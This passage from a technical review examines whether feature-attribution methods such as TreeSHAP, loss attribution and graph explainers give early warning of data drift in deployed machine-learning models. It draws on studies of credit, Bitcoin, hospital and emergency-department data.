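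To see whether the attributions had responded, they ranked the features by mean absolute TreeSHAP score before and after. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The AUC, in percent, refers to the monitored model's own predictions:

| Data | Model | Change | AUC | Top-three overlap | Top five in same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Random forest | Gaussian | 94.71 → 84.55 | 100% | Yes |
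| Consumer survey | XGBoost | Uniform | 85.43 → 79.47 | 100% | Yes |
| Communities and Crime | Random forest | Uniform | 90.16 → 81.09 | 20% | No |
| Consumer survey | Random forest | Gaussian | 87.00 → 86.99 | 100% | Yes |
| Consumer survey, 2020 | Random forest | Natural | 85.90 → 84.54 | 100% | Yes |
| Consumer survey, 2020 | XGBoost | Natural | 85.55 → 82.90 | 100% | No |

In the top two rows, the attributions clearly failed to signal the drift. The synthetic model lost ten points while its five leading features stayed ranked in the same order. The attributions clearly did signal the drift in Communities and Crime, where only one of the top three features remained in the top three.

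Zafar and colleagues conclude that TreeSHAP often stays stable under drift and that nobody should rely on it alone. But their evidence includes tests like the one in the fourth row, where the data changed while the model's performance didn't, and a monitor meant to detect harmful drift should not raise an alarm in those cases.

The full results allow a fairer test. There are 22 combinations of data, model and change, and they fall into two groups with a gap between them. In 11 the AUC fell by at most 1.4 points, and in the other 11 it fell by between 2.7 and 12 points. Suppose we raise an alarm whenever a list of the five leading features changes. The last rows use a *surrogate*, a single decision tree that Zafar and colleagues trained to imitate the model's predictions:

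| Rule for the alarm | Alarms when AUC fell by 2.7 points or more | Alarms when AUC fell by 1.4 points or less |
|---|---|---|
| A feature drops out of the TreeSHAP top five | 7 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| The TreeSHAP top five changes in any way | 9 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| A feature drops out of the surrogate's top five | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| The surrogate's top five changes in any way | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

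By this count TreeSHAP did rather well. It missed four of the 11 harmful changes under the strictest rule, but it gave no false alarms. The sample is small and the same few datasets recur. Two of the published percentages are impossible for lists of five, although correcting them would probably not change the conclusion. The tests also compare only two snapshots, so they don't show whether the attributions would have changed early.

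The surrogate, which Zafar and colleagues prefer for its sensitivity, responded to every injected drift. Its top five features changed even for the random forest on German credit data with Gaussian noise, where the AUC stayed at 75.70. Part of the reason may be that they trained a new tree on the damaged data each time. Small trees are unstable, and this dataset has only about 300 test cases for training one. Comparing two trees trained on different undamaged samples would have shown how much of the change came from this instability.

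Their complete system raises an alarm if any one of its parts does. Besides the two rankings, it includes a check for changes in the inputs and an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence. It raised an alarm in all 22 tests, but none of them was a harmless control, so an alarm that was always on would have done the same. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on catching drift and still need to test for false alarms.

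The component that estimates performance from confidence may deserve more attention than the paper gives it. It stayed within its normal range for the random forest on the consumer survey under both kinds of noise, where the AUC fell by less than half a point. It raised an alarm for Communities and Crime under uniform noise and for the synthetic data under Gaussian noise, where the random forest's top five features hadn't changed. In these few cases, it responded as a monitor of harm should.

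### Why the rankings stayed still

Gaussian noise is very hard to detect from a ranking of features by attribution score. Suppose a linear model has normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1. Adding noise of the same size to every feature raises each standard deviation to 1.41, so every mean absolute score also grows by 41 percent. The ranking can't change, however much accuracy the model loses, but a control chart of the scores would show a jump.

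Tree models respond less, because their predictions level off outside the range of the training data. On the consumer survey, the average scores of the leading features hardly changed, but neither did the AUC. For the synthetic data, Zafar and colleagues compare only the lists of features, so a chart of the scores might still have signaled the ten-point loss. Uniform noise can stretch one feature more than another, which may be why it reordered the lists more often.

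The same problem affects their most alarming result. When they disturbed age and race in the COMPAS data, the random forest began to make far more false positives, meaning that it wrongly predicted that people would reoffend:

| Group | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.84% → 70.39% | 63.93% → 59.78% |
| Privileged | 10.17% → 36.17% | 67.98% → 63.63% |

The gap between the groups widened from 28 to 34 points. Age was not among the top five TreeSHAP features before or after, and the leading attributions remained largely stable. Zafar and colleagues call this a "fairness blind spot", and an auditor who looks only at the ranking would miss the wider gap.

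But the false positive rate can't rise by 33 points while accuracy falls by only 4 unless the model also catches many more of the people who do reoffend, so it must be flagging far more people overall. If half of the protected group did not reoffend, the share of the group flagged rose by about 28 percentage points. A daily count of flagged people would have shown this increase without any labels.

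The distribution of predictions changed, so the distribution of attributions must have changed too, but ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions hid the change. Plotting average signed attributions or comparing whole distributions would have been much more likely to reveal it.

Neither would have shown that the new flags were wrong, or that the errors fell more heavily on one group. Showing this requires outcomes for each group. Zafar and colleagues computed the false positive rates only afterwards, from labels that their monitoring system doesn't use.

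### From changed attributions to changed loss

Decker and colleagues try to estimate how much each feature's shift harms a model's performance. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation, first uses *optimal transport* to pair new records with old ones so that the total distance between paired records is as small as possible. It assumes that each new record is a distorted version of the old one and has the same correct answer. It then switches the features from their old values to their new ones and averages the effects over all orders, as Shapley values do, but it measures the change in the model's loss instead of its prediction.

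Suppose a faulty online form starts doubling debts. A new applicant appears to earn 42 and owe 60, and the method pairs this record with an old applicant who earned 40, owed 30 and repaid the loan. The linear loan model's prediction rises from 27 to 41.6. The right answer for a repaid loan is 0, so the error grows by 14.6. The method attributes +15 of this change to debt and −0.4 to income. If the old applicant had defaulted, the right answer would be 100 and the same rise in the prediction would reduce the error, so debt's attribution would be −15. The ordinary debt attribution rises from +5 to +20 in both cases.

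To test this on tabular data, Decker and colleagues took four datasets and two models for each, blanked a quarter of the values in one column, and filled the gaps with the column's average. They then measured, across 500 test cases, how well each method's score for that column correlated with the true change in loss:

| Method | Range over eight tests | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory Performance Estimation | 0.03 to 0.43 | 0.11 |
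| Variant based on the model's uncertainty | −0.02 to 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Plain difference in attributions | −0.13 to 0.10 | 0.00 |

The new method beat the plain difference in all eight tests, but seven of its eight correlations were 0.12 or lower, too weak to be much use for a single case. It did much better on images with simulated camera faults, where a similar measure ranged from 0.25 to 0.82, compared with −0.01 to 0.32 for the plain difference.

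The zero in the last row counts against attribution monitoring, but the test is harsh. The plain difference is an absolute value, so it can't show whether a change helped or hurt a particular case. For a weekly chart to work, the average change in attributions only has to rise when the average loss does, which could happen even if the two are unrelated in individual cases.

Explanatory Performance Estimation needs correct answers for the old records but not for the new ones. Copying the old answers is reasonable if a faulty form doubled the recorded debts, but if people's debts really doubled, the method may match someone who owes 60 with someone who owed 30 and copy the wrong outcome. The variant based on uncertainty doesn't copy answers, but it will miss failures in which the model stays confident.

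### Testing the loss with labels

A bank that has recent outcomes doesn't have to copy old ones. Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, propose a test based on *risk*, the model's average loss. They hide some of the features by setting them to zero, measure the risk, reveal feature *k*, and measure the risk again. The difference is how much *k* helps. They do this in an old window *p* and a new window *q*, and look for the set of visible features *S* at which the help has changed most:

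$$d_k = \max_S \left| \bigl(R_p^{S} - R_p^{S \cup \{k\}}\bigr) - \bigl(R_q^{S} - R_q^{S \cup \{k\}}\bigr) \right|$$

To set the threshold, they pool the two windows, split the pooled data at random 100 times, and measure how large $d_k$ gets by chance. When there are many features, they sample the sets instead of trying them all.

This test detects the XOR failure that attributions miss, in which the model outputs $x_1$ and is always wrong once $x_2$ moves to 1. When $x_1$ is hidden, the model outputs 0 and is wrong half the time. Revealing $x_1$ lowers the error rate from a half to zero in the old data but raises it from a half to one in the new data. This change from removing 50 points of error to adding 50 makes $d_1$ equal to 1. The test flags $x_1$ because its usefulness has changed, even though $x_2$ is the input that moved, so an engineer would still have to find the cause.

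Panda and colleagues tried the test on eight synthetic streams with known drift times. It caught every drift in seven of them and 80 percent in the other. It gave no false alarms in five streams, but 60 percent of its alarms were false in the worst one. ADWIN, which tracks only performance, did about as well on most of these streams, but it found only 30 percent of the drifts in one where the new test found them all. A separate experiment changed the rule for the correct answer from "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$, or else $x_3$" to "$x_1$ or $x_3$". The new test identified the right features, while two tests on the inputs found none of them.

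The input tests did even worse on five real datasets, where they raised an alarm at every new window. This strongly supports filtering input changes by their effect on the model. Attributions do so without the labels that this test uses.

The test can miss a drift that arises from several features together if no single feature crosses its threshold. Panda and colleagues suggest grouping correlated features, such as yearly and monthly income, before testing. Because the test hides features by setting them to zero, its result also depends on how the data code those features. The test is fast enough for an electricity dataset where new cases arrive about every hour, taking under 150 seconds for a window of 1,000 cases. Its main drawback is that it needs labels in both windows, and a bank would have to wait a year to learn which borrowers defaulted.

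## Whether attributions move before the model fails

To test whether attributions give an early warning, researchers have to track both the attributions and the harm step by step and see which changes first. Szandala and Raczkowski did this for models that classify networks, and registered a prediction for each kind of drift before running the experiments.

### Why attributions might move first

Suppose a bank's model approves an applicant if either payslips or a tax return show enough income. The background is an applicant with neither document. The Shapley values are then:

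| Payslips | Tax return | Model's output | Score for payslips | Score for tax return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bank's model might be able to use either payslips or tax returns to approve people. If a payroll company stops sending payslips, the model still approves the same people, but attribution shifts from payslips to tax returns. This change appears in a chart of attributions but not in a chart of predictions. If tax returns also stop arriving three months later and the model fails, the bank will have had three months' warning. A model that had learned to use only payslips would fail on the day they stopped, the same day its attributions changed, so the bank would have no warning.

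So attributions can move before the model fails only if the model has a fallback, and models often lack one even when the data offer it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half is enough to classify nearly all the pictures, but the networks relied entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the top-ranked components of networks trained on the same task and finds that the networks do respond to the photograph. That response isn't enough to provide a fallback, because the network must still classify the picture correctly once the digit is gone.

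### The experiment

Szandala and Raczkowski generated networks, or *graphs*, of 25 nodes with a few random edges between them. The model has to recognize graphs that contain at least one of two dense seven-node clusters, A and B. Of these graphs, 35 percent contain only B and the rest contain both, so the model has a reason to learn B as well as A.

Each run has 130 steps with 64 graphs per step. The first 45 steps come with labels, which the researchers use to train the model and calibrate the monitor. After that the model stays frozen. In the gradual kinds of drift, A erodes between steps 55 and 79, and B between steps 91 and 115.

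The attributions here come from a second network, also frozen, rather than from Shapley values. This network scores each edge between 0 and 1 for its importance to the model's prediction. A Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the average so far, raises the alarm.

To date the harm, the researchers use *conformal prediction*, a way of turning a model's probabilities into sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe. A bank could take 500 past loans and note what probability its model gave to the outcome that actually occurred. Suppose this was at least 30 percent for nine loans in ten. For each new applicant, the bank then lists every outcome to which the model gives at least 30 percent. An applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying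 gets the set "repays", and one with a 60 percent chance gets "repays or defaults". As long as new applicants resemble the old ones, the sets will contain the true outcome about 90 percent of the time, however bad the model is. (A bad model just produces sets too large to be useful.)

*Coverage* is the share of sets that contain the right answer. In this study, harm begins when a Page–Hinkley test detects that coverage has fallen below 90 percent. Calculating coverage requires labels, but only to evaluate the monitor afterwards.

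### Two repairs to the signal

The signal is the share of importance that the model's key edges have lost since the reference window:

$$D = \frac{\text{importance then} - \text{importance now}}{\text{importance then}}$$

An edge's average importance score can fall even when the model treats the edge exactly as before, because the edge scores zero in every graph that lacks it. If an edge scores 0.5 whenever it is present, and the share of graphs that contain it falls from 80 to 40 percent, its average score falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Dividing the average by the share of graphs that contain the edge gives 0.5 both times. The researchers tested this correction with a decoy, a third cluster that thinned out on the same schedule as cluster A but had nothing to do with the right answer. When they ranked edges by loss of importance, 62 percent of the top-ranked edges helped predict the answer with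 the correction, but none did without it, because edges from the decoy filled the top of the list.

The other fault is that the naive signal depends on how the nodes are numbered. An edge "between node 3 and node 7" is comparable over time only if those numbers mean the same thing in every graph, and in many real networks they don't. The researchers randomly shuffled the node numbers within each graph, which leaves its structure unchanged. The naive signal still moved by 0.69, as if the model had lost 69 percent of its reliance on the key edges, because the shuffle spread the important edges across all 300 possible pairs of numbers. To fix this, the researchers group edges by *structural role*. They sort nodes by their number of edges into four classes (up to 1, 2 or 3, 4 to 6, and 7 or more), and an edge's role is the pair of classes it connects, which gives ten roles. Shuffling the numbers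 does not change the role-based signal at all.

The final signal, however, partly undoes the earlier repair. It divides by each role's frequency in the reference window, which is constant, so the importance falls again when edges vanish. The researchers chose this because dividing by the current frequency cut the median lead under node removal from 13 steps to 6.5. But that drop suggests that about half of the lead came from edges disappearing, which a plain count of edges would also show.

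### Leads under seven kinds of change

Each kind of change had 30 runs with different random seeds:

| Change | Median lead in steps | Runs with a lead | Median lead with a second signal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes of A removed | +13 | 93% | +13 |
| Edges of A thinned out | +9 | 70% | +14.5 |
| Nodes of A removed, irrelevant edges added | +8 | 70% | +8 |
| Edges of A rewired through new nodes | −14 | 7% | +8.5 |
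| A and B destroyed at once | −1 | 3% | 0 |
| Harmless edges added | No alarms | – | 1 alarm in 10 test runs |
| More background edges everywhere | Missed in all 30 runs | – | Alarm in 29 of 30 runs |

The two controls, the sudden collapse and the harmless change, gave the expected results. Leads also persisted on larger graphs. With 100 nodes, the median lead under node removal was 17.5 steps.

The only registered prediction that failed was the one about rewiring. The new edges had the same roles as the ones they replaced, so the total for each role hardly changed. The researchers then added a signal that tracks how importance is distributed among the roles, and this recovered a lead of 8.5 steps. They designed it after seeing the failure, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

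In the last row, covariate drift, random background edges became more common while the clusters stayed intact, and coverage broke down every time. Szandala and Raczkowski had predicted that the alarm would miss this, because the model's reliance on the clusters doesn't change. But in their own figures the signal had a correlation of −0.88 with the loss of coverage, so it did move steadily as coverage got worse. A simpler explanation is that the alarm counts only lost importance, and here the importance of the key roles apparently grew. A two-sided chart, such as a CUSUM with totals for both directions, might have caught the drift, at the risk of false alarms when harmless edges appear.

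The choice of attribution matters more than the choice of detector. In a separate test with ten runs each, four detectors, including CUSUM and a version of ADWIN, gave median leads between 23 and 28.5 steps. A gradient-based attribution led by 22 steps. A score based on whether deleting edges would flip the prediction trailed the harm by 7 steps and never led, because it changes only when predictions are about to change.

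### Testing the fallback

To test whether fallbacks explain the leads, the researchers deleted cluster A from the reference graphs and measured how accurate each frozen model remained. They had set a threshold of 96 percent in advance, and 18 of the 30 models passed. All 30 had learned from the same kind of data, so which ones passed was due to luck in training. Under node removal, all 18 led, by a median of 29 steps. Their median lead was 20.5 steps under thinning and 14 under the mixed change. The 12 models with a weaker fallback had a median lead of −3.5 steps across the gradual changes.

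This is good evidence for the mechanism, although node removal fits it less well than the medians suggest. Since 28 of the 30 removal runs had a lead, at least 10 of the 12 models with a weak fallback must have had one too. A model that scores just under 96 percent may still have a usable fallback, or the alarm may have been responding to the loss of the edges themselves, which would lower the signal whether or not the model had a fallback.

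The timing within the runs also fits. Attributions moved one or two steps after A stopped being useful, and accuracy fell within a step of B disappearing. In between, the model relied on B, its fallback, for a median of 33 steps.

A company could run the same test before deploying a model, but it would need labeled data and would have to guess which cue will erode. A bank can easily delete the payslips and see whether its model still works, but it may not think to delete a cue whose importance nobody has noticed.

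### How much of the lead comes from the schedule

In the gradual runs, B starts to erode 36 steps after A does. Any alarm that responds soon to the loss of A will therefore come before the harm, and a longer gap would have produced a longer lead. Szandala and Raczkowski make the same point. They call the gap the *transitional phase* and find that its length correlates with the lead at 0.79 over 150 runs. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because both durations end when coverage is lost. If the alarm always sounded at step 60, the two would correlate perfectly.

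A bigger worry is that none of the seven changes erodes A and leaves B alone. In the loan example, payslips might stop while tax returns keep arriving for ten years. The attributions would shift in the same way, but the alarm would be false as a forecast of failure. Whether or not the tax returns later stop, the shift shows that the model no longer has a backup source of information, which is worth knowing. How often a second failure follows depends on real-world conditions, and the experiment can't estimate this because it always includes a second failure.

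The measure of harm is also very strict. The models on 25-node graphs were so confident that the conformal threshold was about 98 percent, so a graph classified correctly with 97 percent probability would count as a miss. The threshold fell on larger graphs, to about 87 percent at 100 nodes, and the leads remained, so they don't depend on this extreme setting.

### Bitcoin transactions

Szandala and Raczkowski also tried the monitor on real data, the 203,769 Bitcoin transactions that Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) released in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*. The transactions are grouped into 49 snapshots about two weeks apart. The analytics company Elliptic had labeled some as illicit, such as scams or ransomware, and others as licit. Szandala and Raczkowski cut out a small graph around each transaction, containing other transactions up to two payments away.

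The researchers first injected a staged drift. They drew graphs at random from one fixed pool, so nothing changed except what they altered. They gradually deleted the best-connected neighbor in each graph, and later gave illicit transactions the features of licit ones, as a launderer might. The alarm sounded in all 15 runs, a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell, and never sounded in 15 control runs without drift. They had to measure harm by accuracy because the conformal guarantee had become uninformative. In 14 runs, the threshold for illicit transactions was so loose that the sets almost always included "illicit".

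The schedule matters even more here than in the artificial graphs, because deleting neighbors doesn't cause launderers to disguise their transactions. The alarm detected the deletions, but the harm came from the disguised transactions, which the researchers had scheduled to come later.

It's also unclear how much edges matter in this dataset. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, trained a different type of graph network on it and found that randomly shuffling the edges raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 8.9 points, while removing all the edges raised it by 2.5 points. If Szandala and Raczkowski's model is similar, a drop in the importance of its edges may be a weak predictor of its future accuracy.

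The dataset contains one large natural failure, which came when a dark market, an illegal online marketplace, shut down at step 43. The illicit share of labeled transactions fell from 11.1 percent to 1.8 percent in one step, and the performance of every model Maganti tested collapsed. Weber and colleagues found that even a random forest retrained after every step could not reliably catch the new illicit transactions. The attribution monitor gave no alarm before or after the shutdown in any of 15 runs.

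Szandala and Raczkowski report this as a miss and compare it to their sudden collapse, where no early warning is possible. But their appendix shows that coverage of illicit transactions had already failed in 14 of the 15 runs, a median of three steps (about six weeks) before the shutdown. The monitor did not flag that earlier failure either. Small samples may have played a part, since step 36 contains only 13 labeled illicit transactions.

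Maganti attributes the collapse mostly to fraud becoming rarer, which is label drift. Label drift can't explain the lost coverage, because coverage among illicit transactions doesn't depend on how many there are. With a frozen model, coverage can fall only if the illicit transactions have changed. As under covariate drift, the importance of the key roles rose while coverage fell, so an alarm set to detect only falling importance would not have gone off.

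### Simpler signals

When payslips stop arriving, a count of payslips shows it as quickly as any attribution. For graphs, the equivalent is to compare each node's current number of edges with its number in the reference window. Another option is to compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers the frozen model uses to represent each graph internally. The table shows both next to the attribution signals. For the artificial graphs, each signal's threshold is the lowest that gave no alarms in the 30 harmless runs, and the lead is the median over all 150 runs of the five other changes that involve A. The Bitcoin columns use thresholds carried over without retuning.

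| Signal | Lead, artificial graphs | Covariate drift caught | Lead, Bitcoin | False alarms, Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance lost by key roles | +3 | 0% | +27 | 0 of 15 |
| Distribution of importance among roles | −0.5 | 93% | +30 | 3 of 15 |
| Both attribution signals | +5 | 93% | +30 | 2 of 15 |
| Edges per node | +8 | 100% | +32 | 2 of 15 |
| Embeddings | 0 | 97% | +30 | 3 of 15 |

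Counting edges did best on the artificial graphs, with the longest lead and no missed covariate drift. The case for attributions is that they raise fewer false alarms. At its default threshold, the edge count raised a false alarm in 87 percent of the harmless runs, while the main attribution signal raised none. But a sensible threshold removes that problem, as the table shows, and anyone with a stable reference period can set one. On the Bitcoin data, the difference between zero and two or three false alarms in 15 runs could easily be chance.

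The attribution signal is more closely linked to what the model uses than an edge count is. An edge count can't distinguish the loss of a cue from a harmless change in density, and a new kind of harmless change might well trigger another false alarm. Running both takes little compute, since scoring a batch of 64 graphs takes about 12 milliseconds. The model's own uncertainty, which some monitors use for the same purpose, did not give early warning at any threshold.

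### When a lead is worth having

Thirteen steps could be thirteen minutes or half a year, and their value depends on how soon the labels would have revealed the problem anyway. Szandala and Raczkowski date harm from the moment a detector with immediate access to labels would have noticed it. A lead of zero is therefore as good as having every label at once. If labels arrive late, the attribution alarm gains the whole delay:

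$$\text{head start over labels} = \text{lead} + \text{label delay}$$

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, confirmed that the delay in receiving labels adds directly to the time needed to detect a change. A detector that took 1,300 cases to detect a change in the right answers took 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) gives an idea of how much late labels delay an alarm in practice. Its model predicts which technology workers have sought treatment for a mental health condition, mainly from whether the condition interferes with their work. In the simulation, the link between interference and treatment weakens over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, settles below the safety limit of 70 percent around step 14. An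 alarm based on precision sounds at step 6 if labels are immediate and at step 10 if they take a week, but doesn't sound before the simulation ends if they take a month.

Suppose the steps in the graph experiments were just as long, so that a week is 4 steps and a month is 18. The attribution alarm's head start over labels would be:

| Change | Immediate labels | One week late | One month late |
|---|---|---|---|
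| Nodes of A removed | +13 | +17 | +31 |
| A and B destroyed at once | −1 | +3 | +17 |
| Edges of A rewired, main signal only | −14 | −10 | +4 |

If labels arrived a month late, the monitor would have given a warning before them even in the rewiring case, where the prediction failed. If labels arrive a week late, the monitor is useful for some changes and redundant for others. If labels arrive immediately, the monitor is useful only when attributions move before the model fails, so a company that learns the right answers within minutes has little reason to compute attributions for this purpose.

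The calculation assumes that the attribution alarm goes off. It wouldn't in the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, because the only drift there is concept drift. A bank facing that kind of drift can't detect it until its labels arrive.

How long a team can wait for labels depends on the speed of the drift. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) treats a label delay of a quarter of the drift's length as safe, a delay equal to the drift's length as borderline, and a delay twice as long as unsafe, because by then the labels describe conditions that no longer exist. This is consistent with the mental health simulation, where week-old labels (a fifth of the drift's length) gave a usable alarm and month-old labels (nine tenths) didn't. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that a delay unrelated to the model or the label's value only makes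 accuracy estimates out of date. But waiting longer doesn't remove the bias in labels that depend on the model's decisions, such as a lender's.

An early warning also has to leave enough time to act, and the right action depends on what changed. In one of Oda's simulations, the rule that determined the right answer changed, and retraining raised accuracy from 60 to 86 percent. When only the inputs had drifted, retraining used 2,000 labels and gained 0.2 points. An attribution alarm doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it makes more sense to respond by checking what changed than by retraining. A fraud team can investigate a few hundred recent transactions within days. A lender can't find out early which new loans will default, but it could send more applications to human staff until it knows.

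## Evidence from hospital records and live services

In the timing experiments, the researchers decided when each cue would disappear. Records from hospitals and companies include unplanned faults, so they could show how often a shift in attributions comes before a failure. But it's usually harder to tell from these records when the harm began, or what would have happened without an alarm.

### Attributing the error instead of the prediction

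Lundberg and colleagues used records of 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals between June 2012 and May 2016. They trained a boosted-tree model on the first year of records to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room, using 2,185 features available before surgery. They then ran the model on the next three years as if the hospitals were using it.

They attributed the model's *loss*, here its squared error, instead of its prediction. The calculation still switches features from background values to actual ones, but it measures how much each switch changes the error. A negative score means the feature made the prediction more accurate.

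Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, as a programming mistake might. To see what this does, suppose that operations average 180 minutes in room 6 and 60 minutes in room 13, and that the model predicts 120 when it doesn't know the room. For an operation in room 6 that takes exactly 180 minutes:

| Room label | Prediction | Squared error | Ordinary score for room | Loss score for room |
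|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 120 | 3,600 | – | – |
| Correct | 180 | 0 | +60 | −3,600 |
| Swapped | 60 | 14,400 | −60 | +10,800 |

In the hospital data, the loss score for room 6 likewise changed from negative to positive at the swap. The two rooms handled only a small fraction of all procedures, so the model's average loss showed no sign of a problem.

Ordinary attributions would not have revealed the swap in this simplified model. Scores for operations in room 13 change from −60 to +60, and scores for those in room 6 change from +60 to −60, so if the hospital uses the rooms equally often, the overall distribution of scores stays the same. Lundberg and colleagues note that monitoring the inputs would fail for the same reason. However, a test on all the inputs together might detect that heart operations had apparently moved to another room.

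A simple calculation shows why the swap is hard to detect in the total loss. Suppose the two rooms handle 20 of every 1,000 operations, and durations vary normally around their predictions with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. The swap raises the average squared error from 3,600 to 3,888, which is only 1.8 standard errors in a window of 1,000 operations. The average loss score for the room moves by about nine standard errors. But the plain average error in those two rooms moves by about 13 standard errors, so a hospital that already suspected the rooms wouldn't need Shapley values. Loss attribution is more useful when nobody knows which of the 2,185 features to suspect.

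It also exposed two problems that the researchers hadn't planted. Shortly after the simulated deployment began, the loss score for general anesthesia spiked. At one hospital, a configuration fault had broken the link between two electronic forms, so the system stopped filling in the type of anesthesia. Nobody had noticed the missing entries while cleaning the data.

The other problem developed slowly. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that doctors can treat by *ablation*, which destroys small areas of heart tissue. During the simulated deployment, the hospital began using a balloon catheter that freezes the tissue, other catheters improved, and specialized technicians shortened the preparation. Ablations then took less time than the model predicted, so the atrial fibrillation feature went from reducing the loss to increasing it. Comparing ablations early and late in the deployment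 gave a *p*-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, far too small to be due to chance even among 2,185 features.

This was concept drift, because the same recorded procedure now had a different typical duration. Attributions of the frozen model's predictions can't detect such a change unless the inputs change too. Loss attribution can detect it because it uses the true outcome, but that also means it can't give a warning before the errors occur. A hospital could update the chart daily, since it learns how long an operation took when the patient leaves the room, while a lender would have to wait a year for the same chart.

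The replay also doesn't show how many false alarms a hospital should expect. Lundberg and colleagues present three charts and don't report how many of the others moved. If 2,185 independent charts each gave a false alarm once every 465 windows on average, together they would give almost five per window.

### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021), Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues study ordinary attributions, which don't require outcomes. Their data cover 82,402 adult visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England between April 2019 and April 2020. They trained a boosted-tree model on the first 40,309 visits to predict at triage, the initial assessment, whether a patient would be admitted. They tested it on the 37,367 visits before the first national lockdown began on March 23, 2020, and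 on the 4,726 visits after that.

The researchers converted each patient's SHAP scores into shares that add up to one, and averaged the shares by week:

$$s_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}$$

If only two features mattered and their scores were +2 and +5, the shares would be 29 and 71 percent. The researchers used shares because the overall size of the scores grew as the hospital admitted a larger proportion of patients. But shares also discard information, since they would stay the same if every score doubled. And when one feature's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall, even if the model uses them as before.

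The pandemic reduced the model's AUC from 0.856 to 0.826. Three features accounted for a growing share of the attributions both before and during the lockdown: respiration rate, mode of arrival, and the "triage discriminator", a field for details of the patient's complaint. In the first weeks of March, the weekly AUC had not yet fallen significantly. Duckworth and colleagues therefore suggest that tracking attributions could trigger retraining before performance gets much worse.

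The attributions moved before accuracy dropped significantly, but part of this apparent lead may come from the small weekly samples. The confidence intervals for the two test periods imply that a single week's AUC was uncertain by roughly ±0.02 to 0.03, about as much as the eventual drop of 0.03. Accuracy could have started to fall in early March without this being visible on the weekly chart. A CUSUM on the AUC would have been a fairer comparison because it adds up small declines.

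Simpler measures also changed early. Far fewer people were walking into the department, so a higher proportion arrived by ambulance, and staff recorded vital signs for more patients. Duckworth and colleagues say that this change in record-keeping may explain why respiration rate became more important to the model. A weekly count of walk-in patients or of missing vital signs would probably have given the same warning. The attributions also show that these changes affected the model's predictions, which the counts alone can't show.

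Respiration rate's share of feature importance had also risen in December 2019, when the AUC was stable. The researchers attribute this to flu season and see it as a possible early indicator of viral illness in the community. It could be useful for that, but it would have been a false alarm as a warning of model failure. The study sets no alarm limit, so it doesn't show how many other false alarms would have occurred in the months before the pandemic. The researchers also chose the six features to chart by how much their importance had changed, which they could only know afterwards.

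A hospital usually learns within a day whether an emergency patient was admitted. If it can use these outcomes to calculate the AUC every week, the attributions are mostly useful for explaining a drop. In Southampton, the attributions helped to show that staff had no "COVID-19" category at first, so they entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and recorded the specific symptoms in the triage discriminator.

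### A model can rank patients well and still fail

Whether attributions moved first also depends on how one measures failure. The AUC measures only whether admitted patients tend to get higher predictions than discharged ones, but a hospital that uses the predictions to prepare beds also needs accurate probabilities.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a similar model on 133,814 emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017. They then replayed 455,496 visits from the next six years. For each day, they added up the patients' predicted probabilities of admission and compared the total with the number of patients actually admitted:

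| Model | Mean AUC | Mean daily error, in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 2016–2017 | 0.860 | 0.04 |
| Original model, 2018–2023 | 0.875 | 7.42 |
| Retrained every six months, 2018–2023 | 0.893 | 4.02 |

The error of 0.04 beds comes from the training period, so it understates the error to expect on new data. Still, the bed forecasts got worse over the six years, especially between 2020 and 2022, while the average AUC stayed above its starting value. Someone who used the AUC to judge when harm began might conclude that an alarm in 2020 was false, but a bed manager would find it useful.

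The study pooled its SHAP scores over the whole period, so it doesn't show whether attributions would have given that alarm. It does show how the inputs changed, using the *population stability index* (PSI), a common measure of drift. PSI divides a feature's values into bins and compares each bin's share in the old data, *p*, with its share in the new data, *q*:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

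A PSI above 0.25 conventionally means a high degree of drift. For the presenting complaint, the model's third most important feature, PSI exceeded 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters. An alarm set at that limit would have gone off about four years before the model's worst quarter, the first of 2022, and stayed on almost continuously, so it would have been useless for deciding when to retrain the model.

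### An alert at Google

Taly and Sato give the best-known account of attribution monitoring in a live service. In October 2019, a monitoring service alerted Claudiu Gruia, a Google engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of users. The attribution of one feature, F1, had suddenly dropped. Another team produced F1, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing for many cases. Gruia retrained the model, which then relied more on two other features, F4 and F6, and its quality recovered.

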